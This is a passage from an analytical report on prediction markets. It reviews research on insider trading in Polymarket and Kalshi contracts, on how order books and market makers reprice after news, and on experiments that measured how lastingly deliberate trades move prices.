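The win rate is less striking than it sounds. Profit is one of the five signs, so the screen favours winners. A win rate also means little without the prices paid, since bets at 70 cents should win 70% of the time without any secret information. Mitts and Ofir report that the result is more than 60 standard deviations above chance, but with so many pairs, a gap of about six percentage points would be enough for that if the pairs were independent. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the method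 "just a statistical screen" and accepts that it cannot show that any particular trader obtained information improperly. Mitts and Ofir consider $143 million a lower bound because the screen misses small bets and careful insiders, but it may also include lucky or well-read traders, so the true figure could be lower.

Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, whose study Nechepurenko describes, examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. For each account, they simulated 10,000 trading histories by keeping the events, sizes, prices and times of its trades but randomly switching buys and sells. They called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of its simulated histories. About 3.1% of accounts qualified, but luck alone could put up to 5% above that threshold, so this share is weak evidence of skill. The better evidence is that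 44% of accounts that looked skilled in one set of events also looked skilled in another, compared with about 10% for mutual fund managers.

This test detects skill of any kind, including that of a basketball fan who reads injury reports quickly. It also needs a long record, so it cannot identify someone who opens an account for a single bet. To find such people, Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged an account if its owner opened it in the week before an event, traded only on that event, stopped trading afterwards, and both traded and earned at least $1,000. This produced 1,950 suspected insiders, with a median profit of $2,758. Their net buying predicted outcomes very well, largely because accounts that lost money could not qualify. Nechepurenko lists innocent people who fit the same description: newcomers drawn in by a big story, users who open accounts to collect promotional rewards, and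 regular traders who use a new account each time for privacy.

The leakage score in Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* looks at prices and ignores accounts. It is the share of a contract's total price change that took place before the public news:

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price).

A contract that opens at 20%, stands at 60% just before the news and ends at 100% scores 0.5. The score doesn't distinguish a leak from a good public forecast, since both raise the price early. It also depends heavily on which time is chosen for the news. For a contract on US forces entering Iran by April 30, 2026, Nechepurenko got 0.11 using the time of the first article and −0.33 using an hour before official resolution. The score excludes contracts that open below 10% or above 90%, so it can't be used for one that starts at 1%. Only one of the 18 Iran markets that Nechepurenko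 tried to score met all the requirements.

### The figures on military longshots

News reports in 2026 said that longshot bets on military action were winning about half the time. Gizmodo, for example, credits such figures to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), which studied all 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled by mid-March 2026. The study defines a longshot as at least $2,500 in bets by one account within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. That 35% ceiling is much higher than the 1% at which the most dramatic jumps begin.

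Of 66,425 such bets, 14% won. The win rate was 25% for political markets as a whole, 23.5% for elections and 51.8% for military and defence markets. No longshot cost more than 35 cents, so if prices were correct, at most 35% of a large number of independent bets should have won, well below the rate for military and defence markets.

The bets were far from independent, however. One surprise strike can settle many contracts at once, adding dozens of wins if dozens of accounts have bet on them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that Donald Trump's 2024 victory produced many winning longshots without any insiders, because prices had been too low. It considers leaks more plausible in military markets because some winning accounts had near-perfect records and winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in most of the last twelve hours before markets closed. But it counted those hours back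 from Polymarket's resolution, not from the event, so some of those bets may have come after the first reports.

Its closer study of the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites on June 21, 2025 avoids this problem by leaving out bets made after the strike. Eight accounts placed winning longshot bets on contracts for that day or the next two, mostly in the hours before the strike, and made $1.8 million. The contracts for the two days before June 21 drew only one longshot bet on a strike. Four of the eight accounts had almost no losing trades and hardly sold anything as the price rose, which is consistent with a trader who was sure of the result, but also with a lucky gambler who wasn't watching the price.

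Contracts on exact dates make both explanations more likely. In 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the average price was 43 cents for contracts covering more than a week and 10 cents for those covering a single day, so somebody who knows the date earns far more from a one-day contract. But if six different new accounts bet on a strike each day of a 30-day month, the six that bet on the day it happens will seem to have known, and few people will look for the 174 that bet on other days.

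### Venezuela and the Nobel Peace Prize

In the early hours of January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Secret planning for the operation had begun by December 8, according to Nechepurenko. Prosecutors say that Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, helped plan it and bet on it. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that the indictment lists 13 purchases of Yes contracts between December 27 and January 2, for about $33,934 in total, including bets that Maduro would be out of power by January 31. The alleged profit was about $409,881, so Van Dyke would have paid an average of 7.6 cents for each dollar received. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* reports that prosecutors also say the markets gave these events low probabilities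 at the time.

Polymarket flagged the trades to the government, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment on April 23. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. In October, a judge in Manhattan considered whether the bets could count as insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The defence failed to have the case dismissed, and the trial opened on December 8, 2026. ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026) reports that Van Dyke's lawyer told the jury that the bets did not rest on secret information, and that nobody had yet ordered Maduro's capture when Van Dyke placed them.

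This second point matters for prices as well as for the law. Someone who knows that an army is preparing a raid has strong evidence that the raid will happen, but can't be certain. They might reasonably think a contract trading at 7 cents is worth 50 or 80 cents, but not 100.

Statistical tests can miss a case like this. Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied three accounts that bet heavily on Maduro's removal, including one whose profit matched the figure in the indictment to the dollar. Their main test classified all three as lucky because it cannot detect skill from a single bet.

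The 2025 Nobel Peace Prize is a clearer example of a price moving before the announcement. On the evening before, Polymarket gave the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado a chance of about 4%. Overnight the price rose above 70%, and the Norwegian Nobel Committee named her the next morning, October 10. Officials then investigated the bets, as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes. To justify a rise from 4% to 70%, evidence must be about 56 times as likely if Machado had won as if she had not. No public news was that strong, but the committee had already made its choice, so somebody could have known it. The papal conclave left far less opportunity for a leak, because the cardinals were locked in and the smoke rose just after they decided.

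### What informed trades add to the price

If insiders regularly bet before events, watching their accounts should help predict those events. Fan and colleagues tested this on conflict ladders. They first split each trader's profit into the part that came from the event happening at all and the part that came from when it happened. Someone who bought the February 28 contract on Iran for 20 cents, when the December contract cost 75 cents, later made a profit of 80 cents. About 7 cents of that came from the strike happening at all, and 73 cents came from it happening so soon.

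Gains and losses from betting on when events would happen added up to $836 million, more than the $662 million from betting on whether they would happen. The top 1% of winners took 80% of the timing profit. Some of them seem to be skilled. Of accounts that stood out in the earlier half of the ladders, 22.5% also did so in the later half, compared with 9% of the others. The apparently skilled accounts traded in large amounts and mostly by leaving offers in the order book, which would be unexpected from someone with an hour's notice of an air strike.

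The researchers then tried to predict whether an event would happen within one or three days, using current prices and the recent net buying of four groups: new accounts, accounts skilled at timing, the largest 1% of accounts, and everyone else. They scored each forecast by how often it ranked a day that was followed by the event above one that was not. For the three-day forecasts, prices alone scored 0.935, and adding the groups' net buying lowered the score to 0.923. No version of the test improved on prices by more than 0.001.

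This result is compatible with insider trading. When an insider buys, the price rises, so a forecast based on the price already includes part of what the insider knew. Fan and colleagues read their ladders once a day, at midnight Universal Time, so a trade placed 71 minutes before the news can easily fall between the last reading and the event. The effect of a few real insiders may also be too small to see in an average over hundreds of ladders. But the result does count against the idea that an observer could get regular advance warning by following new or large accounts.

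Other traders seem to try to copy possible insiders. In a follow-up, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* looked at accounts that bet on few topics and won at least three quarters of their longshot bets. Around major military events, these accounts bought first, and large professional traders and automated accounts followed. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* counts 152 such accounts in military markets, with winnings of more than $8 million. It selected the accounts for their success, so the order of the trades is more informative than the high returns. If others quickly copy a suspicious purchase, the price soon reflects its information, leaving less for a later observer to use.

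### Does insider trading help or harm?

Some commentators see no reason to exclude insiders from prediction markets, which exist to collect information that people would otherwise keep to themselves. The Adam Smith Institute's *But, but, insider information is the very point of prediction markets* argues that insiders' bets put private information into prices, where everyone can learn from it. Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, calls such betting "ethically repulsive" but agrees that it gives these markets an advantage over other ways of forecasting.

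City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* offers some support for this. In it, Gómez-Cram describes evidence that a minority of traders does most to make prices accurate. But that minority consists of accounts with long winning records, which research or speed could explain. The same team found that more trading by the 1,950 suspected insiders did not significantly reduce errors in prices. One possible reason is that insiders who want to buy cheaply have a strong incentive to wait and hide, so the public may learn little from them until it is too late to matter. In the Iran contract, the price was still far below 50% shortly before the strike, even after some of the suspicious purchases.

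The opposing argument is that insiders take money from everyone else, who may eventually leave. Mitts warns in the Columbia Law School interview that ordinary customers will avoid a platform known for insider trading. Market makers, who lose to better-informed traders, can also protect themselves by offering worse prices. With fewer ordinary traders, people who do honest research would make less profit. Theory does not settle the matter because, as *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* explains, traders without information make research worth paying for but can also push prices away from their correct values.

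There is little sign so far that users are leaving. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reported in April 2026 that Polymarket's daily users had more than tripled in a year, to over 150,000, although suspicious bets had been in the news for months. The losses may be too small for most people to notice. The $143 million that Mitts and Ofir estimate is about 0.3% of the $54.4 billion that the collective counts as wagered on Polymarket up to mid-March 2026. The share would be much larger in the few markets where insiders are most likely.

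Military contracts raise a further problem, because a price accurate enough to alert the public to a coming raid also alerts the target. The case for rewarding information is much stronger when traders produce it themselves. Mitts points out that some Polymarket traders built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election and also knew things that the rest of the world did not. An exchange could ban trading on stolen secrets and still reward that kind of work.

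## How the order book reprices when news breaks

Leaks and good guesses can move a price early, but Prevost's price was still below 2% when the white smoke rose, and Huang's was below 20% until Nvidia's filing. The rest of each rise came once the news was public. After news breaks, the price changes when somebody accepts the offers in the order book or when the traders who posted them cancel them.

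### The first minutes

Suppose a contract last traded at 1 cent, nobody is offering to buy, and the order book holds these offers to sell Yes:

| Price in cents | Contracts on offer | Cost of all of them | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | 500 | $10 | $12 |
| 5 | 300 | $15 | $27 |
| 20 | 100 | $20 | $47 |
| 60 | 50 | $30 | $77 |

Then news breaks that the event has happened. The first trader to read the report can buy all 1,150 contracts for $77 and collect $1,150 later if the report is true. That purchase moves the last-trade price from 1 cent to 60 cents, although 1,000 of the contracts cost 5 cents or less and the average price was 6.7 cents.

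A buyer who thinks the report has only a 30% chance of being true should still buy everything up to 20 cents, and stop there. A partial jump can therefore mean that the fastest traders have seen the news but aren't sure it's true.

The people who made these offers stand to lose $1,073 in total, so any who see the report in time will cancel. Buyers then need less money to push the price up. If the owners of the offers at 20 and 60 cents cancel first, $27 is enough to clear the remaining offers. If everyone cancels, the old offers disappear without any trades.

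Buyers have an advantage in this race because only one of them has to be quick, while every owner of an old offer has to cancel it in time. Someone who offered 200 contracts at 1 cent last week and is asleep when the news breaks will sell them at that price. Many of these owners are not professionals. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) cites Kalshi's estimate that big institutional market makers account for only about 5% of matched bids. The rest come from more than 2,000 smaller market makers, some of them individuals.

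New offers then appear near the new value. Somebody who owns contracts and would rather have cash today, or who still has doubts about the report, offers to sell at 97 cents. The next buyer pays 97, and another trader offers to buy at 95. Counting a missing offer to buy as zero, the two usual measures of the price would go through these values, in cents:

| Moment | Best offer to buy | Best offer to sell | Last trade | Midpoint |
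|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | none | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the $77 purchase | none | 97 | 60 | 48.5 |
| After a purchase at 97 | none | 97 | 97 | 48.5 |
| After an offer to buy at 95 | 95 | 97 | 97 | 96 |

Somebody chose the 60 before the news, and 48.5 is halfway between 97 and zero, so neither of these middle values is anyone's estimate of the probability. A website that shows the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents would display 0.5%, 60%, 97% and 96% in turn. On a chart, one person buying some old offers can look like traders gradually becoming convinced.

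Outsiders find it hard to observe the race. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), a study of a panel of 600 Polymarket markets, notes that Polymarket's public order-book feed shows which side of the book changed but not which side started a trade. The blockchain records who started each trade but not the offers that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them.

### Why market makers fear better-informed buyers

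A market maker who offers to sell at 2 cents cannot tell whether the next buyer is an amateur who is guessing or someone who has just read the announcement. In a 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, the market maker loses money to customers who know more and has to earn it back from everyone else through the spread.

For an event contract, the condition is simple. Let P be the fair price in cents for someone who has not seen the news, s the amount that the market maker adds to P when offering to sell, and α (alpha) the share of buyers who know that the event will happen. Each sale to an ordinary buyer earns s on average. Each sale to an informed buyer loses 100 − P − s, because the contract will pay 100. The market maker breaks even or better only if

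s ≥ α(100 − P).

Bartlett and O'Hara give the example of a contract at 50 cents. If a fifth of buyers are informed, the market maker has to add 10 cents and sell at 60.

The condition is much stricter for longshots. If the fair price is 1 cent, an offer to sell at 2 cents breaks even only if no more than one buyer in 99 knows that the event will happen, which may well be true before the news. Once a report is out and half of the buyers have read it, the lowest safe price is 50.5 cents, and if 95% have read it, about 95 cents. Under this formula, it therefore makes sense for market makers to cancel their offers at 2 cents and post new ones in the nineties, even if they haven't yet checked the report.

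A second model from 1985, by Albert Kyle, explains how prices respond to trading when the news is still private. Market makers see only the total amount of buying and selling, and raise the price in proportion to net buying, so an informed trader buys a little at a time, hidden among other people's orders. The price impact of each contract, called Kyle's lambda, is larger when more of the trading comes from people with information. After public news, traders have to buy quickly, because anyone who buys slowly will lose the cheap offers to someone else.

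### What market makers earn on Kalshi

Bartlett of Stanford and O'Hara of Cornell tested these ideas in a paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, using 41.6 million Kalshi trades in 478,167 markets between July 2021 and March 2026. Kalshi records which side of each trade accepted a standing offer, so the researchers could calculate the profit of whoever made the offer once the contract paid out.

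One study compared "single-name" markets, such as whether a chief executive will leave, where a few people may know the answer, with "broad-based" markets, such as where a share index will close, where nobody is likely to. As Kyle's model predicts, price impact was higher in single-name markets, where 1,000 contracts of net buying moved the price about 1 cent more than in broad-based ones. The moves also lasted, with a statistically significant temporary component in only 7% of markets, not much more than the 5% expected by chance.

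Spreads were only slightly wider in single-name markets than in broad-based ones, although the formula implies that market makers should charge much more in single-name markets or leave. Traders who accepted an offer paid about 3 cents more than the midpoint on average, which at a price of 50 cents would cover losses to only 6% of buyers. Yet market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based ones. They gained 16.34 cents on each of the 63.4% of single-name contracts they won and lost 23.13 cents on each of the others.

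Most of this profit came from customers who paid too much for Yes on events that did not happen. Bartlett and O'Hara compare the business to insurance, with the market maker collecting small premiums and occasionally paying a large claim. Their figures ignore trading fees and assume that market makers hold every contract until it settles. That assumption seems reasonable, since market makers on Polymarket held 92% of their positions to the end in markets that depend on a single event. Holding to the end also means that when the price suddenly jumps and the event happens, they lose the full difference between the price at which they sold Yes and 100.

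Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, students who had heard about Jeff Bezos's plans from his stepson bought No contracts on whether he would attend. Market makers still made $29,274, because other customers bought 518,000 Yes contracts at an average of 19 cents.

In January, Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its earnings call. The co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price jumped to about 90 cents. Then traders realised that the rules required the exact phrase. Over 40 minutes, they bought 210,000 No contracts and 71,000 Yes contracts, and the price fell below 40 cents. Market makers lost $85,407 during the call.

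### Whether one-sided buying gives a warning

The Netflix case suggests that market makers might be able to spot trouble from the trading itself. Bartlett and O'Hara divided each market's trading into $500 blocks, measured how one-sided each run of 20 blocks was, and checked whether market makers lost money on the next block. They kept only blocks with average prices between 30 and 70 cents, because trading always becomes one-sided when an outcome is nearly certain.

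In single-name markets, one-sided trading predicted losses for market makers only when it was extreme. When trading was most balanced, they made an average of $41 per block. In the most one-sided fifth of cases, where about 95% of the money was typically on one side, they lost an average of $12. At the most extreme imbalances, they lost an average of $68 per block and lost money on 59.4% of blocks.

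In single-name markets, the direction of the buying helped predict the outcome. Among the most one-sided blocks, the event happened 35.9% of the time after mostly Yes buying and 22.0% after mostly No buying. There was no such pattern in broad-based markets. Heavy buying there may only mean that the share index or the price of Bitcoin has just risen, and it can fall again before the contract pays.

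This warning is useful to a market maker but weak for predicting the event, which still failed to happen nearly two times in three after heavy Yes buying. The test also excludes contracts below 30 cents. A contract at 1 cent may trade so rarely that the news breaks before there are 20 blocks to measure.

### How far prices move in the first minute

In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) studied how prices respond to public news by matching Kalshi's quotes for 1,438 National Basketball Association games with a timed record of play. This gave them 409,512 observations, each of one contract in one minute. To estimate how far prices should have moved, they built a statistical model that calculates each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price, the score and the time left, but not the live price.

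Prices moved in the right direction but not far enough. When the model's probability changed by 10 percentage points within a minute, the midpoint on Kalshi changed by only 6.4 points on average. In the final stages of close games, it changed by about 5.1 points. For every 10 points by which a price fell short, it made up 1.5 points in the next minute, 2.0 within five minutes and 2.4 within fifteen.

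Angelini and De Angelis also report a larger correction of 4.6 points within five minutes, measured relative to the model's own later changes. That figure is less convincing because if the model exaggerates the effect of a basket and its estimate then moves back, the price will seem to catch up without moving. The model was also not clearly a better forecaster than the market, since the average squared gap between forecast and result was 0.164 for both. Part of the delay may also come from dividing time into minutes, because when a team scores in the last seconds of one minute, trades a few seconds later count towards the next.

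In liquid markets, prices adjusted more fully to striking events, such as three-point shots, changes of lead and long scoring runs, than to less visible ones. This difference shrank in thinner markets, probably because traders noticed the event but found too few offers to trade against. The estimates imply that it reversed only in markets much thinner than average. These effects were a fraction of a percentage point, while a change of lead moved prices by about 4.5 points.

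Traders could not easily have profited from the delay. Trading on every gap between the model and the market would have gained about 0.4 cents per contract at midpoint prices, but traders have to buy at the higher quoted price and sell at the lower one, so they would have lost about 1.2 cents.

### Faster reactions in football

Studies of Betfair found that prices adjusted almost at once to most goals. *Information and Efficiency* (2013), by Karen Croxson and James Reade, examined goals scored just before half-time. Play stops during the break, so a price that has fully adjusted should not move. From 53 matches, Croxson and Reade concluded that prices update "swiftly and fully".

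Gauriot and Page (2020), in *How Market Prices React to Information*, used a much larger sample of 7,703 matches and compared 5,176 shots that hit the goalpost, of which 970 went in and 4,206 bounced out. Whether such a shot goes in is nearly random, so the near misses show what would have happened without a goal. The researchers calculated the profit from buying the shooting team's contract at the first price after each shot. If that price is right, buyers should earn no more after a goal than after a near miss from the same part of the pitch. They earned 1.1 cents more per $1 contract, which is not distinguishable from zero (uncertainty range −1.5 to 3.1 cents).

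The exception was goals that broke a tie in the last 15 minutes. The first price after these goals was about 17 cents too low, so a contract worth 90 cents would have traded at 73. Gauriot and Page say such goals typically take a contract from near zero to near $1, which makes them the closest match in this research to the jumps in event contracts. Most of the error disappeared quickly, though some remained five minutes later. The estimate comes from only 296 shots, but it remained significant after they corrected for the 132 situations they tested. The version they published in 2026 again reports that prices react too little to large shocks at first, but only briefly.

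This agrees with the earlier finding that sports prices move too little when the evidence is strong. It also suggests that the basketball and football results conflict less than they seem to. Goals are rare and obvious, while a basketball game produces new information every few seconds. After a goal, Betfair also normally suspends the match's markets and cancels the standing offers, so trading restarts with an empty book. On Kalshi, the old offers stay in the book during basketball games, and the price can't move past them until they are gone.

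Limited budgets may explain why large shocks are harder to absorb. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows that prices react too little when traders disagree beforehand and can invest only a limited amount. At 1 cent, $100 buys 10,000 Yes contracts, but at 97 cents it buys only 103. The few traders who still doubt the news can buy No at 3 cents, so $100 gets them 3,333 contracts. One doubter can match more than 30 believers who have the same budget. The price stays below the level that most traders think is right until traders bring in more money.

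This explanation is weaker for official announcements, which hardly anyone doubts. It fits better when the news is strong but leaves room for disagreement, as with an early media report or a goal scored with minutes left to play.

### Announcements at a known time

The US Federal Reserve, by contrast, announces its decisions at known times, so market makers can cancel their offers a minute beforehand and return once they have read the decision. Traders can also work out in advance what each possible decision would mean for every contract.

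Swanson, Wang and Wu (2025), in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations*, studied Kalshi's contracts on interest rates, inflation, jobs and economic growth from July 2021 to January 2025. Their most dramatic example is June 15, 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.75 percentage points, more than investors had expected. A contract on whether the rate would be above 2.25% after the July meeting had traded at about 10% in May. It rose to about 80% within minutes of the June announcement, though part of the increase since May may have come before the announcement.

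The contract stopped at 80% because the June decision made another large rise in July much more likely but did not settle the question. Unlike traders betting on the name of the next pope, these traders could also check their new price against a far larger market, interest-rate futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Investors use these futures to bet on or insure against rate changes, and the rate implied by the futures rose from about 1.8% in May to about 2.3% within minutes of the June announcement.

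Scheduled news also attracts more people willing to take the other side of a trade. On days with a Federal Reserve decision, trading in contracts on the following meeting was about 18 times as heavy as on days without major announcements (uncertainty range roughly 9 to 36). Spreads were typically 1 cent for contracts near the middle of the price range.

Contracts on unlikely outcomes had far less trading and sometimes wider spreads. Even among the interest-rate contracts, half of the daily records, which exclude days without trades, show only one or two trades. A surprise that makes an unlikely outcome come true therefore affects the contracts with the thinnest order books.

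### When trading stops

Kalshi does not automatically stop trading whenever important news breaks. The Prevost contract stayed open after the cardinal's announcement, and the Netflix contract traded throughout the earnings call. Staying open gives the fastest traders time to buy outdated offers. A suspension like Betfair's would prevent this.

News that breaks while an exchange is closed can make the price jump with no trades in between, because traders have time to reconsider their offers before anyone can accept them. Regular closures are now short. Swanson and colleagues report that Kalshi closes only from 3 to 5 a.m. Eastern time on Thursdays, for maintenance. Their earlier draft, from March 2025, gave the usual trading hours as 8 a.m. to midnight, with longer hours for some special events.

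Technical changes can remove offers from an order book without any news. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) examines April 28, when Polymarket moved to a new trading platform. Spreads widened by about 36% on average, and missing quotes became more common in at least 95% of the markets studied. Neither change was as large on any of the 21 comparison dates. With fewer offers left, even a small purchase could have moved a price a long way.

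## Whether thin trading causes swings of its own

A small order can move the price a long way when the order book is thin. In the example above, one $77 purchase moved a contract from 1 cent to 60. That buyer had read a report, but the same purchase by someone who hadn't would have moved the price just as far. This doesn't show that thin books explain the jumps that end near 100%, because keeping a false price that high is very expensive.

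Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and a trader pushes the price of Yes to 97 cents although there is no news. Anyone who doubts the new price can buy No for 3 cents, and to hold the price, the trader has to buy a Yes share for every No share they buy. If doubters spend $1,000 on No, the trader has to spend more than $32,000 on Yes, with a 99% chance of losing all of it.

A small false price rise is much easier to sustain than a large one. If a trader pushes the Yes price of a 1% event up to only 6 cents, No costs 94 cents and is worth 99, and few people will tie up money for months to gain about 5%. Thin trading can therefore plausibly keep a 1% event at 6%, but not at 97% unless nobody is watching the contract.

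### Telling news from an empty order book

The clearest sign that a jump reflects news is a timestamped report, such as Nvidia's filing on Jensen Huang. If no report appears within a few hours, a thin order book becomes a more likely explanation. News is also more likely to be the cause if the price stays up, or if it rises on other exchanges, where traders can read the same report.

The amount of money behind a jump is harder to interpret, because real news may move the price with almost no trading as sellers who see the report cancel their offers. Trading after the jump is more informative. If people buy and sell thousands of contracts at around 97 cents, many of them have risked their own money at the new price.

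A price jump can be wrong even when it follows a news report with a known date and many people are trading. On election night in 2000, television networks declared George W. Bush the winner at 1:20 a.m. Central time, and the Bush contract on the Iowa Electronic Markets rose to nearly $1. But the contract paid out on the popular vote, which Al Gore won. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, suggest that traders had confused the popular vote with the Electoral College. Traders corrected the price only slowly, during the day after the election.

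### What it costs to move a price

Ibrahim and Zaki estimated how much money it takes to move prices on Polymarket, using 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025. They worked from completed trades because they had no record of past order books. For each contract, they fitted a straight line relating price changes over short intervals to net buying in dollars. If $10,000 of net buying typically went with a rise of 2 percentage points, for example, a 5-point move would cost $25,000. They left out the 44,976 sharp, one-sided moves whose news coverage they were studying, along with an hour around each.

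The median cost of a 5-point move was $21,773, but it varied by subject from $6,800 for culture to $110,183 for sport. It also rose steeply with a market's prominence, which Ibrahim and Zaki measured here by the number of earlier trades. The table divides the sharp moves into five equal groups.

| Prominence of the market | Median cost of 5 points | Moves followed by a news citation within 7 days | Cost divided by citation rate |
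|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Second | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Third | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Highest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

Ibrahim and Zaki's figure of $0.7 million to $1.0 million for moving a market and having the press quote it comes from the last column. It is roughly the amount somebody would have to trade, over many attempts, for each news article that cited the market's odds, not the cost of a single move. The amount traded overstates the expense, because the buyer ends up owning contracts and can sell them again. Markets that are cheap to move are no cheaper by this measure, because journalists rarely quote them.

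These costs are rough estimates. News often brings buyers and raises the price at the same time, so a buyer without news might need more money than the fitted line implies. Ibrahim and Zaki also detected a reliable effect of buying on price in only 43% of the contracts they tested. They tested only contracts with at least 1,000 trades, which leaves out the thinnest ones, and again excluded the last 48 hours before resolution.

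Extending the line to a rise from 1% to 99% gives a cost of about $427,000 for the median contract, and about $101,000 using the median cost for the least prominent fifth. A straight-line estimate is unreliable over so large a change, but the figures suggest that a lone buyer with no news would need a great deal of money to push an ordinary contract that far if other traders kept adding offers.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that only 16% of large political trades on Kalshi used up offers at more than one price, as the $77 purchase did. The paper grouped trades into one order only if they had the same timestamp, so it missed buyers who split an order over several minutes.

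### Experiments with deliberate pushes

Ordinary trading records don't show what a price would have done without a particular buyer, so researchers have placed trades at random and watched what happened. Rhode and Strumpf did this on the Iowa Electronic Markets before the 2000 election. Rasooly and Rozzi (*How manipulable are prediction markets?*, 2025) used Manifold, a site where most trading is in a play currency that users could convert into donations to charity. They later repeated the experiment with Sweepcash, a Manifold currency that users could exchange for dollars.

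| Experiment | Money used | Initial move | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2000 | $3,116 over 11 rounds | about 2.5 cents in contracts on the winner | half after two hours, none after twelve |
| Manifold, play currency, 2023–24 | no more than about $2 per market | 5 points | 75% after a week, 69% after 30 days, 56% after 60 days |
| Manifold, Sweepcash, 2024–25 | $15.72 per market on average | 4 points | part of it after six days |

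In Iowa, Rhode and Strumpf used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which candidate to buy, and traded late in the evening, when few people were watching. The exchange had two kinds of contract on the same election, one on the winner and one on each candidate's share of the vote. In seven of the eleven rounds, they traded only one kind and the price of the other hardly moved, which suggests that most traders did not treat the purchases as news. When the researchers bought both kinds at once, as someone with real information might, the effect on prices lasted about a day.

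Rasooly and Rozzi worked on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to a trade that pushed the price up, a trade that pushed it down, or no trade, and followed prices for 60 days. Immediately after the trades, prices in the first two groups were 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. This gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. In the 110 Sweepcash markets, prices again moved part of the way back, but the markets pushed up stayed above those pushed down on every day measured.

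The pushes may have lasted so much longer on Manifold partly because fewer people traded in each market. About a thousand people were trading in Iowa's presidential markets, while the average Manifold market in the experiment had attracted 27 traders. Within Manifold, too, busier markets recovered faster. Over the first week, traders reversed 33% of the push in markets with many traders and 17% in those with few. They reversed about 51% in markets with more trading over the previous 24 hours and 19% in the rest. Prices also recovered more in markets whose question appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where traders could find another estimate, though that difference could be due to chance.

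The way Manifold sets prices probably contributes as well. Traders there buy from an algorithm that holds a stock of Yes and No contracts. In the simplest version, with y Yes contracts and n No contracts in stock, the price of Yes is

n/(n + y),

and the algorithm keeps the product of n and y constant. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A trader who spends about 106 units of play currency receives about 201 Yes contracts, which leaves roughly 905 Yes and 1,106 No in stock and raises the price to 55%. The price then stays at 55% until somebody else trades. On Kalshi or Polymarket, a market maker can bring the midpoint back by posting new offers, without a trade.

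Neither experiment tested anything like a jump from 1% to 99%. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that were expensive to move, which removed many with prices near 0% or 100%. They suspect a much larger push would have faded faster, because traders would have found the new price harder to believe.

An attack on TradeSports, an Irish exchange, supports that suspicion. On October 15, 2004, the price of a contract on Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. The exchange said that one investor's large trades had caused the drop. Rhode and Strumpf estimated that the trades involved about $20,000 and found that the price returned to its earlier level within the hour. The price changes in this attack and a smaller one on the same contract in September were about ten times as large as any other in their data over a similar time. They estimated that the October trader would have lost more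 than 10% by buying back immediately.

The attack may still have been worth the money if the aim was publicity, since news of a brief swing can reach many people who never learn that it reversed. *The Wall Street Journal* covered the attack, and Rhode and Strumpf note that a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000.

### When traders correct a false price, and when they don't

In theory, prediction markets resist manipulation because anyone who pushes a price away from its correct value gives better-informed traders a chance to profit by pushing it back. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average, because the chance to profit from the manipulator's mistakes encourages other people to do research. This works when traders do not know which price the manipulator is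 aiming for.

Early laboratory results suggested that markets could resist manipulation. In a 2006 experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders earned a bonus if the median price was high. The others knew these traders wanted to push the price up and allowed for it, so the attempts failed.

The argument is weaker when traders cannot tell a manipulator from somebody with information. A person who sees a price rise from 50% to 55% may reasonably think the buyer knows something. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. After a 5-point push, the price moved only about 40% of the way back, even though none of the traders changed their beliefs in response. The traders disliked risk, so each bet only a limited amount against the new price. When the traders instead adopted the market price as their own belief, the effect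 of the push lasted indefinitely.

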